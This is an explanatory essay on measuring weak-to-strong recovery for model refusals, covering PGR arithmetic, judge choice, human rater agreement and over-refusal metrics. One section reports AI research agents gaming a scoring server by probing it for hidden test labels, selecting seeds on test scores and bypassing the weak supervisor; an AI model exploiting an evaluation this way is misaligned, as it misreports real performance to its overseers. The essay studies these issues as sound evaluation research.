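# Measuring weak-to-strong recovery for generated refusals when no grader can be fully trusted

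## What performance gap recovered measures and what a generated refusal lacks

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's flawed labels and ends up better at the task than that model. Researchers study it because they expect to face a similar problem in supervising future models. Developers now steer language models largely by having people rate responses and then reinforcing the highly rated ones in training. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. If models come to do things that people cannot reliably assess, human feedback will be weak supervision of a stronger system. Nobody can study that situation directly yet, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed an analogy that researchers can test today, with a small model in place of the human and a large model in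 place of the future system.

Researchers usually report the result as a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR), which is easy to compute when the task has an answer key. Safety researchers care a good deal about whether models refuse harmful requests, but a refusal is free text and has no answer key.

### The three-model experiment

The experiment needs a task, a set of labelled examples and a way to score a model on examples outside its training data. A *gold label* is a label that the researchers treat as correct for the purposes of the experiment. Gold labels mostly come from human annotators or from answers that anyone can check. Burns and colleagues then train three models:

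1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels (fine-tuning is further training on a particular task). This is the *weak supervisor*. They run it on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions, mistakes included, as weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model on gold labels instead. This is the *strong ceiling*, and its score stands for what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

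All three models then take the same test, and the researchers score them against gold labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the ratio out in words, which in the terms used here become:

PGR = (strong student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling's score − weak supervisor's score)

In a side experiment on image recognition in Burns and colleagues' paper, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test pictures right. The strong ceiling, built on a much later vision model called DINO ViT-B/8, got 74.9%. A student built on the same vision model but trained on AlexNet's labels got 64.2%. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. With a smaller DINO model, the student got only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because the ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR compares a student with what the same model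 could have been under good supervision, so it doesn't show which of two students would be better to use.

Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

### Reading the number

At a PGR of 0, the student performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and at 1 it matches the ceiling. The formula allows values outside this range, but *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), which defines the same ratio with errors in place of scores, notes that the value usually lies between 0 and 1.

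A negative value normally means that the student scored below its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that one method using several weak supervisors averaged −167.60 with one student and −337.10 with a smaller one, on a scale where 100 is full recovery. Such values can reflect a very poor student or a ceiling only slightly above the supervisor's score. If the ceiling is two points above the supervisor, a student four points below the supervisor gets a PGR of −2, or −200 on the scale above. If the ceiling is below the supervisor, the PGR is best discarded, because the denominator is negative and a student worse than its supervisor gets a positive value.

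A performance gap recovered (PGR) above 1 means the student outperformed the model trained on gold labels, which can happen by chance. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students only on the weak labels that a separate predictor rated as probably correct. On multiple-choice questions, PGR exceeded 1 in three of eight teacher–student pairings, but the student's lead over gold-label training was statistically significant in only one of the eight. They call a result "super-recovery" only when the lead is significant, and "near-lossless" when the test finds no significant difference in either direction. The same distinction seems appropriate when reporting a PGR only slightly above 1, such as 1.03.

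The recovered share that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report is not quite PGR, because it starts from the untrained student's score instead of the weak teacher's. In one pairing, the teacher scored 43.1% and the untrained student 73.8%. The student reached 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on gold labels. They report a recovery of 12.2%, whereas the PGR formula gives 83%, nearly all of which comes from the student's lead over the teacher before any training on weak labels. The same difference will appear with refusals whenever the strong student is a chat model that already refused a good deal before the experiment.

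### Who is allowed to know the answers

The scores come from gold labels whichever baseline one picks. In a footnote to the third step, Burns and colleagues write that there will be no ground truth for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, but that they use gold labels today "for scientific and evaluation purposes". They also report that they checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and that they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard.

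The concession is reasonable, because the experimenter needs the answers to tell whether the student, which has to learn without them, learned anything. But it requires a task whose answers somebody already knows.

A classification item meets that condition. In one of the language tasks, the model sees a science question with a candidate answer and outputs 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Tasks that involve generating text can also meet the condition. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles in which the model writes out a move, and since each position has one best move, scoring only requires comparing two strings. Their remaining task used *preference pairs*, each made up of two fixed responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. A *reward model* learns from such pairs to give any response a numerical score, and it too can be right or wrong about each pair. Weak-to-strong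 recovery was poor on this task. The paper leaves "complicated generative tasks" to future work.

Suppose a prompt asks for instructions on poisoning someone. One model declines in a sentence. Another declines and adds the number of a crisis line, a third explains in general terms why poisons are dangerous, and a fourth opens with a warning and then gives the recipe. A person could write a good refusal to use as a *gold response* for training the strong ceiling, but matching the student's response against it would not give a valid score. Two good refusals may share few words, and the warning in the fourth response may match the gold refusal better than the third response does. Scoring therefore requires a *judge* to read each response and decide whether it amounts to a refusal. The judge can be a model, a classifier, a fixed rule or a person.

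Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, measured recovery on both classification and generated text. In their safety task, the model classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The weak model scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.181. This is a sound measurement of whether a model recognises a harmful prompt, but it doesn't measure whether the model would refuse to answer one. For toxicity, they scored generated text with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling, where lower is better. They print a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives 0.627; the printed figure matches the share of the gap that the student did not close. A reader can correct this error using the three scores in the table,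 but can't correct any errors Perspective API made in producing those scores.

### A policy, a label and a score

To compute PGR for refusals, an experimenter first needs a policy on which prompts call for refusal, a label for every response, and a rule that turns the labels into one score per model. Papers often settle all three in the wording of a judge's instructions, which makes them easy to mistake for a single choice.

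The policy comes from outside the response. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the judge's instructions include a setting that marks each prompt as harmful or benign. A refusal is correct if the prompt is marked harmful, but the same refusal is an error called *over-refusal*, or declining a harmless request, if the prompt is marked benign. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes an example. When asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, Llama-2 replied that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

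Some policies sort prompts into more than two categories. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts them into benign, dual-use (where the user's intent is unclear) and malicious. It describes training based on the safety of the output, whether or not the model refuses. In controlled experiments, a model trained this way responded more safely to dual-use prompts than one trained to refuse. Under such a policy, a careful partial answer can be right, but counting refusals would mark it wrong. The natural measure is then the *safe-response rate*, the share of harmful prompts to which a model responds without giving harmful help.

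The label depends on how each response is read, and the categories differ from paper to paper. Al Hasan and Biswas use refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *Safety Mid-Training* has only "answer" and "refusal" in its classification prompt, and instructs the judge to count a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer. *Enmo Safety* (2026) shows how much such rules can matter. A refusal detector and a language-model judge both labelled 410 responses, and they agreed on 52.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. The detector looked only at the opening of a reply and missed refusals phrased as redirection. The two methods would have given an experimenter quite different numbers to put into the PGR formula.

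### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Even if the policy and the labels are beyond dispute, the rule that combines the labels into a score can reverse the result. In an invented example, the weak supervisor refuses 70% of harmful prompts and complies with 80% of harmless ones. The strong student refuses 99% of harmful prompts and complies with 70% of harmless ones, while the strong ceiling scores 95% on both.

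| Score | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 70% | 99% | 95% | 1.16 |
| Compliance with harmless prompts | 80% | 70% | 95% | −0.67 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 84.5% | 95% | 0.475 |

The same three models and the same labels can lead to three different conclusions without any arithmetic error, depending on which prompts are scored. The student appears to surpass full supervision if only harmful prompts are scored, weak supervision appears to do damage if only harmless ones are, and the average of the two looks like an ordinary partial recovery of about half the gap.

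The score on harmful prompts alone is the least defensible of these, since a model that refused every request would get 100% on it and a PGR of 1.2. On the average, that model would score 50% and a PGR of −1.25. But the average depends on how the two kinds of prompts are weighted. If harmful prompts have weight *w* and harmless prompts have weight 1 − *w*, PGR in this example is (39*w* − 10) / (15 + 10*w*), which is negative when *w* is below about 0.26 and greater than 1 when *w* is above about 0.86. An equal split is a convention, and a developer whose users send a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one might well reject it.

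F1, another combined score in recent use, is the harmonic mean of recall (here the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses) and precision (the share of its refusals that fall on harmful prompts). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* because they found that separate refusal rates on harmful and benign requests do not allow a direct comparison between methods, and they wanted one number for the balance of safety and usability. In one of their comparisons, which is close to the invented example, a safety-training method called R2D raised Qwen3-8B's refusal of harmful requests from 73.6% to 98.5%. It also raised refusal of benign requests from 11.8% to 71.8%, and F1 fell from 76.5% to 62.9%.

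F1 also has an implicit weight, because precision depends on the test's ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. The invented student has a PGR of 0.60 on F1 when the two kinds are equal in number, but 0.45 with the mix that Chen and colleagues used, which was 313 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

Across 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones. They conclude that any single-number summary of safety discards information that matters. PGR requires a single number for each model, so it is safest to compute it separately for harmful and harmless prompts and report the raw rates alongside it.

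### The missing grader

An experimenter can settle the policy and the scoring rule by announcing them in advance. Readers who disagree with these choices can still see them and redo the calculation. But the labels depend on a judge reading each response correctly, and the judge's mistakes are not visible in the final score. The experiment therefore needs a *trusted grader*, a judge whose errors are known to be too small, or too evenly spread across the models, to change the conclusion. The spread matters because a judge may make errors at a rate that depends on which model wrote the response, which is called *differential judge error*. The experiment imitates a situation in which the available supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises, so that situation has no judge good enough to trust.

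Researchers have three main options. They can use a stronger model or human raters as the judge and treat those labels as gold for the duration of the experiment. They can limit weak-to-strong experiments to tasks that already have gold labels, such as classifying prompts or choosing between two fixed responses. Or they can drop PGR for generated refusals and report a measure that doesn't require a strong ceiling, or one that doesn't require a judge.

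## The case for using a stronger model or human raters as the judge

Several weak-to-strong experiments on free text have already used a stronger model as the judge. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, used GPT-4o to grade students built on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Zhu (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, reported scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-bench, two benchmarks graded by a language model. The defence of this practice is that the judge only measures the student and never trains it, which answers the objection that the experiment is supposed to simulate a world without a capable judge.

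### Measuring without training

The strong student learns from the weak supervisor's labels or responses. The judge reads the student's responses only after training has finished, so the judge cannot affect what the student learns. Switching to another judge changes the estimate of the responses' quality but not the responses themselves.

The gold labels that Burns and colleagues used have the same role, since the student never sees them. Someone who accepts an answer key for science questions can hardly object in principle to a judge for refusals. They can object that the judge is less accurate than the key, but that is a reason to look for a better judge. (Whether an experiment with a borrowed judge still resembles the future problem is a separate dispute.)

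The judge doesn't have to be more capable than the student overall, because the experimenter can give it information the student lacks. In Somerstep and colleagues' mathematics task, GPT-4o had the answer key and checked whether each response matched it in reasoning and final answer. A refusal judge could likewise have a note that the prompt is harmful, a copy of the policy and an example of a good response, which would make judging a response easier than writing a good one without that help.

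Another argument for using human judges for refusals is that people decide which requests a model should decline, whereas the best move in chess doesn't depend on what people think. A model judge that applies a refusal rule is imitating human judgment, so if it disagrees with the people who wrote the rule about what the rule requires, they have the better claim to be right.

All this depends on keeping the judge out of training, which can easily go wrong in two ways. The first is using the judge to write the gold responses that train the strong ceiling. If GPT-4 writes those responses and then grades all three models, it may give the ceiling extra credit for answers that resemble its own. Suppose the true scores are 60 for the weak supervisor, 75 for the student and 80 for the ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. If the judge overrates the ceiling by five points, PGR falls to 0.60, although the student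 has not changed. The judge should therefore not also supply the gold responses.

The judge can also influence the student through selection, when a researcher tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best score. Burns and colleagues had this problem with gold labels, so they kept some tasks and GPT-4 in reserve. With a borrowed judge, the equivalent precaution is to develop the method against one judge and report the final result from another.

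### What a capable judge can detect

Somerstep and colleagues give a good example of what a strong judge adds. They told small models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, to answer questions like a pirate, and trained stronger students on the answers. They then had GPT-4o score each student response ten times, with separate 1-to-10 scores for content and style, and averaged the results.

In one of their methods, a small model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-2 as the small model, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.42 for style and only 3.79 for content on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. It had learned to talk like a pirate but had also picked up Llama-2's mistakes. In the method they propose, the strong model sees some of the weak answers as examples, writes its own answers to the remaining training questions, and trains on those. A student trained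 this way scored 7.99 for style and 7.33 for content.

A student might learn both the polite wording of a refusal and a poor sense of when to refuse from its weak supervisor. A judge that scores the wording separately from the decision to refuse could catch this, but matching against a gold response probably would not. Averaging ten GPT-4o scores gives a steadier result, but if GPT-4o consistently overrates a certain kind of response, the average will overrate it just as much.

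These experiments don't yield a PGR. They compare the student with the strong model before any fine-tuning, and the pirate task has no gold-trained ceiling. Somerstep and colleagues chose the untuned model as the baseline because, they argue, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model without weak supervision.

### MACPO's experiment on harmlessness

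Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) come closer to the case of refusals in *MACPO*, because they trained and tested students on harmful prompts. They used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B as weak supervisors and Llama2-70B as the strong student. All four were base models, with no training as chat assistants.

Lyu and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, and in each, crowdworkers chose between two replies from a model. PKU-SafeRLHF also labels whether each reply is safe, and they kept only examples in which the preferred reply was safe. They took 10,000 training examples from each set and split them in half. They trained the weak supervisors on the human-preferred replies in the first half. For the second half, they kept only the questions and had the weak supervisors write the answers.

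In the plain version of the experiment, the student simply trains on those answers. MACPO, short for multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, starts from that student and continues for three rounds:

1. Each weak supervisor answers every question, and the student keeps the answer that it finds least surprising, meaning the one to which it assigns the highest probability per word.
2. A second copy of the student, which has learned from examples of bad behaviour, writes a bad answer to the same question.
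3. The student trains on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one.
4. The weak supervisors train in the same way, with the improved student's answers as their good examples.

The main scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, come from a reward model trained by an outside group. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the plain student scored 58.49 and the MACPO student 70.25 after three rounds. On PKU-SafeRLHF the scores were 51.44 and 63.49.

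Lyu and colleagues then checked the result with GPT-4o, using 100 random prompts from each test set. GPT-4o judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour one position. On the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts, it preferred the MACPO student on 76 and the plain student on 10, with 14 ties. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it preferred the MACPO student on 83 and the plain student on 2.

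Human raters compared MACPO with three other methods, including an adaptation of the confidence method from Burns and colleagues, which mixes the weak supervisors' answers with the student's own. The raters preferred MACPO to this adaptation by 69 to 14 on HH-RLHF harmlessness and by 90 to 1 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The MACPO results are about the strongest evidence in these studies for using a stronger model or human raters as the judge. Three quite different judges agree that MACPO made the student less harmful, by large margins. It is hard to think of a judge error that would produce all of these results if the student had not improved.

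### Where MACPO's judges part ways

The agreement is weaker on how the other methods compare with each other. For each of the three methods that human raters also saw, the table below gives the reward model's score and MACPO's lead, which is the number of prompts out of 100 that MACPO won against that method minus the number it lost. RLCD trains on pairs of responses that the strong model writes under contrasting instructions. In self-rewarding, the strong model scores its own responses.

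| Method compared with MACPO | Reward score, HH-RLHF harmlessness | MACPO's lead (GPT-4o) | MACPO's lead (humans) | Reward score, PKU-SafeRLHF | MACPO's lead (GPT-4o) | MACPO's lead (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 59.23 | 44 | 27 | 53.77 | 59 | 75 |
| Self-rewarding (best round) | 57.77 | 60 | 47 | 60.38 | 26 | 40 |
| Confidence method | 59.29 | 73 | 55 | 50.83 | 73 | 89 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model, GPT-4o and human raters all rank the methods in the same order. On HH-RLHF harmlessness, the reward model rates the confidence method level with RLCD and ahead of self-rewarding, but GPT-4o and the human raters both rank it last. In both of their evaluations, MACPO's lead over the confidence method is nearly 30 points larger than its lead over RLCD. An experimenter using only the reward model would have missed this gap between the confidence method and RLCD.

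One possible reason is that the reward model isn't a stronger judge in any ordinary sense. It has 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the weak supervisors and a tenth as many as the student. It also gives a single number, which Lyu and colleagues read as helpfulness on one set of prompts and as harmlessness on another. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who introduced HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models trained mainly to judge one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other. A general-purpose reward model may not be that bad, but its score on a harmful prompt could easily mix helpfulness with harmlessness.

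GPT-4o and the human raters also differ on individual test sets. Averaged over all three test sets, including helpfulness, their figures for MACPO's lead are never more than 2.4 points apart. But on HH-RLHF harmlessness, GPT-4o's figure is 13 to 18 points higher than the humans' in every comparison, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it is 14 to 16 points lower. With only 100 prompts, a rough calculation suggests that five of these six gaps could be due to chance, but within each dataset they are all in the same direction.

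Such a gap is also hard to interpret. The human raters were told that a harmless model should refuse to engage in harmful behaviour and offer a safe response instead, while GPT-4o was asked to score harmlessness without being given a definition, so the two may have applied different policies. The appendix describes the raters only as people with undergraduate degrees and doesn't report how many there were or how often they agreed. Two humans might therefore have differed by 15 points as well, in which case GPT-4o would be as good a judge as either of them.

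In this experiment, Lyu and colleagues used the reward model's scores both to measure results and to choose which training round of MACPO and of the self-training methods to send to GPT-4o. The choice seems harmless here, since the later judges confirmed the result, but it shows why a second judge is worth having.

### The missing ceiling

Lyu and colleagues don't report a Llama2-70B trained on human-preferred replies, so their results lack the ceiling needed to compute PGR under any of the three judges. They could have trained one with a single extra run, because the datasets contain human-preferred replies to the second half of the questions. They set those replies aside and had the weak supervisors answer instead.

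Computing PGR would have required choosing a ceiling for each student. For the plain student, the natural ceiling is the same model fine-tuned on the human-preferred replies. The MACPO student also learns from bad answers, so its fair ceiling would be the same model trained with DPO on human-labelled pairs. If the MACPO student were measured against the plain student's ceiling, a PGR above 1 might only mean that DPO works better than plain fine-tuning.

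The weak score is ambiguous as well, because MACPO improves the weak supervisors along with the student. By the last round, all three supervisors score higher than the best competing students. PGR will look much smaller if it is measured from the improved supervisors than from the original ones, so an experimenter should choose which to measure from before training begins.

For helpfulness, we can at least work out the sign of the plain student's PGR, which is negative for any ceiling above the weak supervisors' scores. On a sample of 100 questions, the reward model gave the three weak supervisors between 42.31 and 42.94 and the student 37.96. This student appears to be the plain one, which scored 38.30 on the full test. With a ceiling of 60 and the lowest-scoring supervisor as the baseline, PGR would be about −0.25.

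Even with a ceiling, the scoring would have made PGR hard to calculate. GPT-4o and the human raters compared MACPO with one rival at a time, but PGR needs a score for each model. An experimenter could get these scores by comparing the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling with the same fixed opponent and using each model's win rate.

A subtler problem with the reward scores is that PGR can change with how they are transformed. Doubling every score or adding ten points to each leaves PGR the same, because the change cancels out. But Lyu and colleagues pass each reward through an S-shaped function, which compresses differences among very high values and among very low ones. Suppose every response from a given model gets the same raw reward, with 0 for the weak supervisor, 1 for the student and 3 for the ceiling. PGR is then 0.33. The S-shaped function turns these rewards into 50.0, 73.1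 and 95.3, which raises PGR to 0.51 even though the judge's raw rewards are the same. A share of harmful or safe responses avoids this problem because it can be interpreted directly.

Unlike MACPO, Ye and colleagues report a judge's scores on generated text for the weak model, the student and the ceiling. These are toxicity scores, and the corrected PGR for them is 0.627. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences turn negative and the signs cancel. The printed value of 0.373 comes from subtracting the ceiling's score from the student's, which is an easy mistake to make because it gives a positive number that looks right.

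Even the corrected figure is of little use for measuring refusals, because Perspective API rates how toxic a text is. A calm, courteous recipe for poison need not be toxic in that sense, so a judge can rate toxicity accurately without measuring whether the model refused.

### How far human raters agree

Answers to some of MACPO's test questions seem easy for a person to judge. One question asks for the most vile thing a person could say to hurt someone's feelings. The plain student answered, "You are worthless." The MACPO student explained that such language can damage people and that everyone has value, without stating that it would not answer. Another model opened as if it could not think of anything and then supplied the insult. Most readers would classify all three correctly, but a rule that looks for refusal phrases might misclassify the last two.

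The figures from HH-RLHF are less encouraging. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 examples, a rate they call poor. Choosing at random between two replies would give 50%. They had already removed examples where the crowdworker's preference was weakest, so the rest should have been among the clearer cases.

The 63% covers all 320 examples, of which perhaps 100 concerned harmlessness, given that about 31% of the comparisons in the source dataset do by the published counts. Agreement on the harmlessness examples may have been higher or lower. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

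Some of the disagreement was by design, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own idea of what is harmful and chose them for the quality of their writing, not their agreement with anyone. A refusal experiment could get more reliable labels by giving raters a written policy and a few worked examples, and by having several people read each response. If each side in the HH-RLHF comparison were right equally often and their mistakes were independent, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. A majority vote would then be right about 85% of the time with three such raters and about 90% with five.

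That calculation assumes there is a right answer. When raters disagree about whether a model should explain how to pick locks, more votes only show which opinion is more common. Experimenters can settle such cases by writing the policy in more detail, and any remaining disagreement is then more likely to be due to error.

Model judges may already do better than a single crowdworker. The largest reward model that Bai and colleagues trained learned only from crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is plausibly because training on many people's choices averages out individual quirks. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended reply 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%.

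But the same test found a type of error that would matter a great deal for refusals. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other confidently gives an explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the confident reply much higher. A refusal judge has to favor the less complete reply whenever the fuller one is harmful, and a judge that generally favors full answers may do this poorly.

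Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair were good. They give several possible reasons, including that good replies are rarer in the training data and closer together in score. This could make PGR hard to measure, because the student and the ceiling may both write good refusals, and the experiment depends on measuring the gap between them.

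Preferences are a limited standard. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies. The other reply became the preferred one, but it may still have been harmful. A model trained on such replies could set a rather low ceiling, which would inflate the student's PGR. The safety filter that Lyu and colleagues applied to PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this problem. For a refusal experiment, raters should label each response as safe or unsafe on its own, whether or not they also compare it with another.

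Human labels are also expensive in the numbers needed to measure PGR precisely. Suppose raters read responses to 100 harmful prompts from each of the three models and find safe-response rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. Even with perfect raters, sampling error gives a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 1. With 1,000 prompts the interval narrows to about 0.35 to 0.65, but that takes 3,000 readings, or 15,000 if five raters read each response. This cost is the practical reason to have a model judge read every response and people label a random subset. The human labels can also be used to correct the model's scores.

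### Harm that only an expert can see

Human raters can agree with each other and still all be wrong. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred replies with broken links. Raters who don't check a link are unlikely to check whether a chemical procedure would succeed.

If two models are asked for help making a toxin, one might write a menacing recipe that would produce nothing, while the other declines to give a recipe but, in discussing the general chemistry, mentions the one step that a would-be poisoner was missing. A rater without training in chemistry would probably mark the first response as harmful and the second as safe, while a chemist might do the reverse. The lay rater's mistake would also tend to favour the stronger model, which is more likely to know the missing step. On such requests, a lay rater may already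 be in the position that Burns and colleagues expect people to be in with future models.

How much this matters depends on the policy. If the score is whether the model declined, a lay rater can usually tell, and the useless recipe counts as a failure because the model tried to comply. Scoring the safe-response rate requires the rater to know whether the response would really help someone do harm. This more nuanced policy is arguably better for users, but lay raters can't reliably apply it to the prompts where a mistake would be most serious. An experimenter who adopts it should have specialists judge the responses to technical prompts, or report those prompts separately with the simpler score.

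## The case for keeping to tasks with gold labels

An experimenter doesn't need a judge if the models assess responses instead of writing them. The responses are fixed before the experiment starts, people label them once, and every model takes the same test. The results could also be useful for generation, because a model that can reliably tell good refusals from bad ones could help train another model to write good ones. Burns and colleagues had this use in mind when they hoped that weak supervision might lead to "superhuman reward models or safety classifiers", which developers could use to align superhuman models.

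### Turning a refusal into a choice between two replies

For the request for poisoning instructions, a preference pair might consist of a short refusal, labelled as better, and a recipe that opens with a warning. A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the refusal higher. Calculating PGR then requires only the share of pairs that each of the three models gets right. Guessing would get 50% right.

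Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set out the usual training recipe. The difference between the two scores becomes a probability through an S-shaped function:

P(reply A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the refusal scores 2.0 and the recipe 0.5, the model gives the refusal an 82% chance of being the better reply. The weak supervisor produces a probability like this for each of the student's training pairs, and the student trains to match it.

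None of these models writes a reply, so differential judge error cannot arise. The labels may still be wrong, but random mistakes do little damage. Suppose the true accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%, and one test label in ten is wrong at random. The measured accuracies fall to 66%, 74% and 82%, but PGR stays at 0.5. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If annotators tend to prefer vague replies to careful ones, the ceiling can learn this preference from its training labels and then get credit for it on the test.

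### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues had the least success with reward modelling. They used the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors. On the language tasks, students typically recovered about half the gap with plain training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training recovered only about 25%, but the median recovery with an added confidence term was nearly 80%. With smaller students, the confidence term did slightly worse than plain training.

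Two changes helped with reward modelling. The first was to train the student on the text of the conversations and replies before it saw any weak labels. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have given the student help that a real weak supervisor could not.

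The second change was to stop training earlier. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, apparently because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point added about 5 percentage points, and the two changes together brought PGR to 30–40%. But finding that point required gold labels, so Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't offer it as a method.

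"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not explain why reward models did so much worse than the language tasks. Their poor result weakens the case for training a generator with a weakly supervised reward model, because that plan depends on the task where recovery was lowest.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, recovery on preference pairs could be far higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies, and the test included pairs from datasets the models had not trained on.

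Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

Such gains can come from correcting the weak labels, as in one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method starts with the strong model's own preference between the two replies, before any training. It then uses the supervisor's confidence and how far the two models agree to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong. The student trains on the corrected labels, its predictions help to correct them again, and the cycle runs twice.

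Much of the recovery therefore seems to come from what the strong model already knew. Wen and colleagues say they allowed methods whether or not they relied on generalization from weak labels, which is a broader scope than the 2023 experiments had. The models and data also differed, so the rise from about 10% to 97% does not measure progress on a single problem.

Results on other tasks were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project published in April, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. The researchers let themselves retune each method's settings for the new task, but not change the method.

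Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It raised the evaluation score itself (not the PGR) by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking Sonnet for a one-token choice between A and B was too crude a way to elicit its preferences. Because they tried only one method, the result is little evidence about the others, but so far nobody has shown that the PGR of 0.97 carries over to a production model.

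### How the agents exploited exact labels

The agents had no access to the labels for the training or test data. They could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

Agents could recover individual labels from changes in PGR. If an agent changes its answer on one pair and leaves the rest alone, PGR rises when the new answer is right and falls when it is wrong. Agents used this to obtain the labels of the five test examples they were least sure of. In another exploit, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues accept that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. A cap on submissions prevented this only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

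Some exploits didn't need the server. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the code task, agents grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also ran the code against tests. These methods skipped the weak supervisor, and those that relied on patterns in the data still did well on the harder mathematics and code problems set aside to test generalization. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but none of them had predicted the hacks.

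Using a borrowed judge instead of gold labels would not have helped with any of this. A judge behind the same server would have leaked its verdicts in the same way, and the agents could also have learned which phrases led to favourable verdicts. With gold labels, the cheating was at least fairly easy to recognise, because running the code is not a way of learning from a weak supervisor.

Pairs about refusals could contain shortcuts of their own. If the preferred reply nearly always begins with an apology, a student can score well by looking for apologies. Experimenters can guard against this by including pairs in which the harmful reply apologises and the safe one does not. They should also test the final method on a dataset they did not use to develop it.

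### Testing on a different set of harmless replies

Le and colleagues ran that kind of test on reward models, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a supervisor and a student on one dataset, then tested both on the other two in the same group. The supervisors had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

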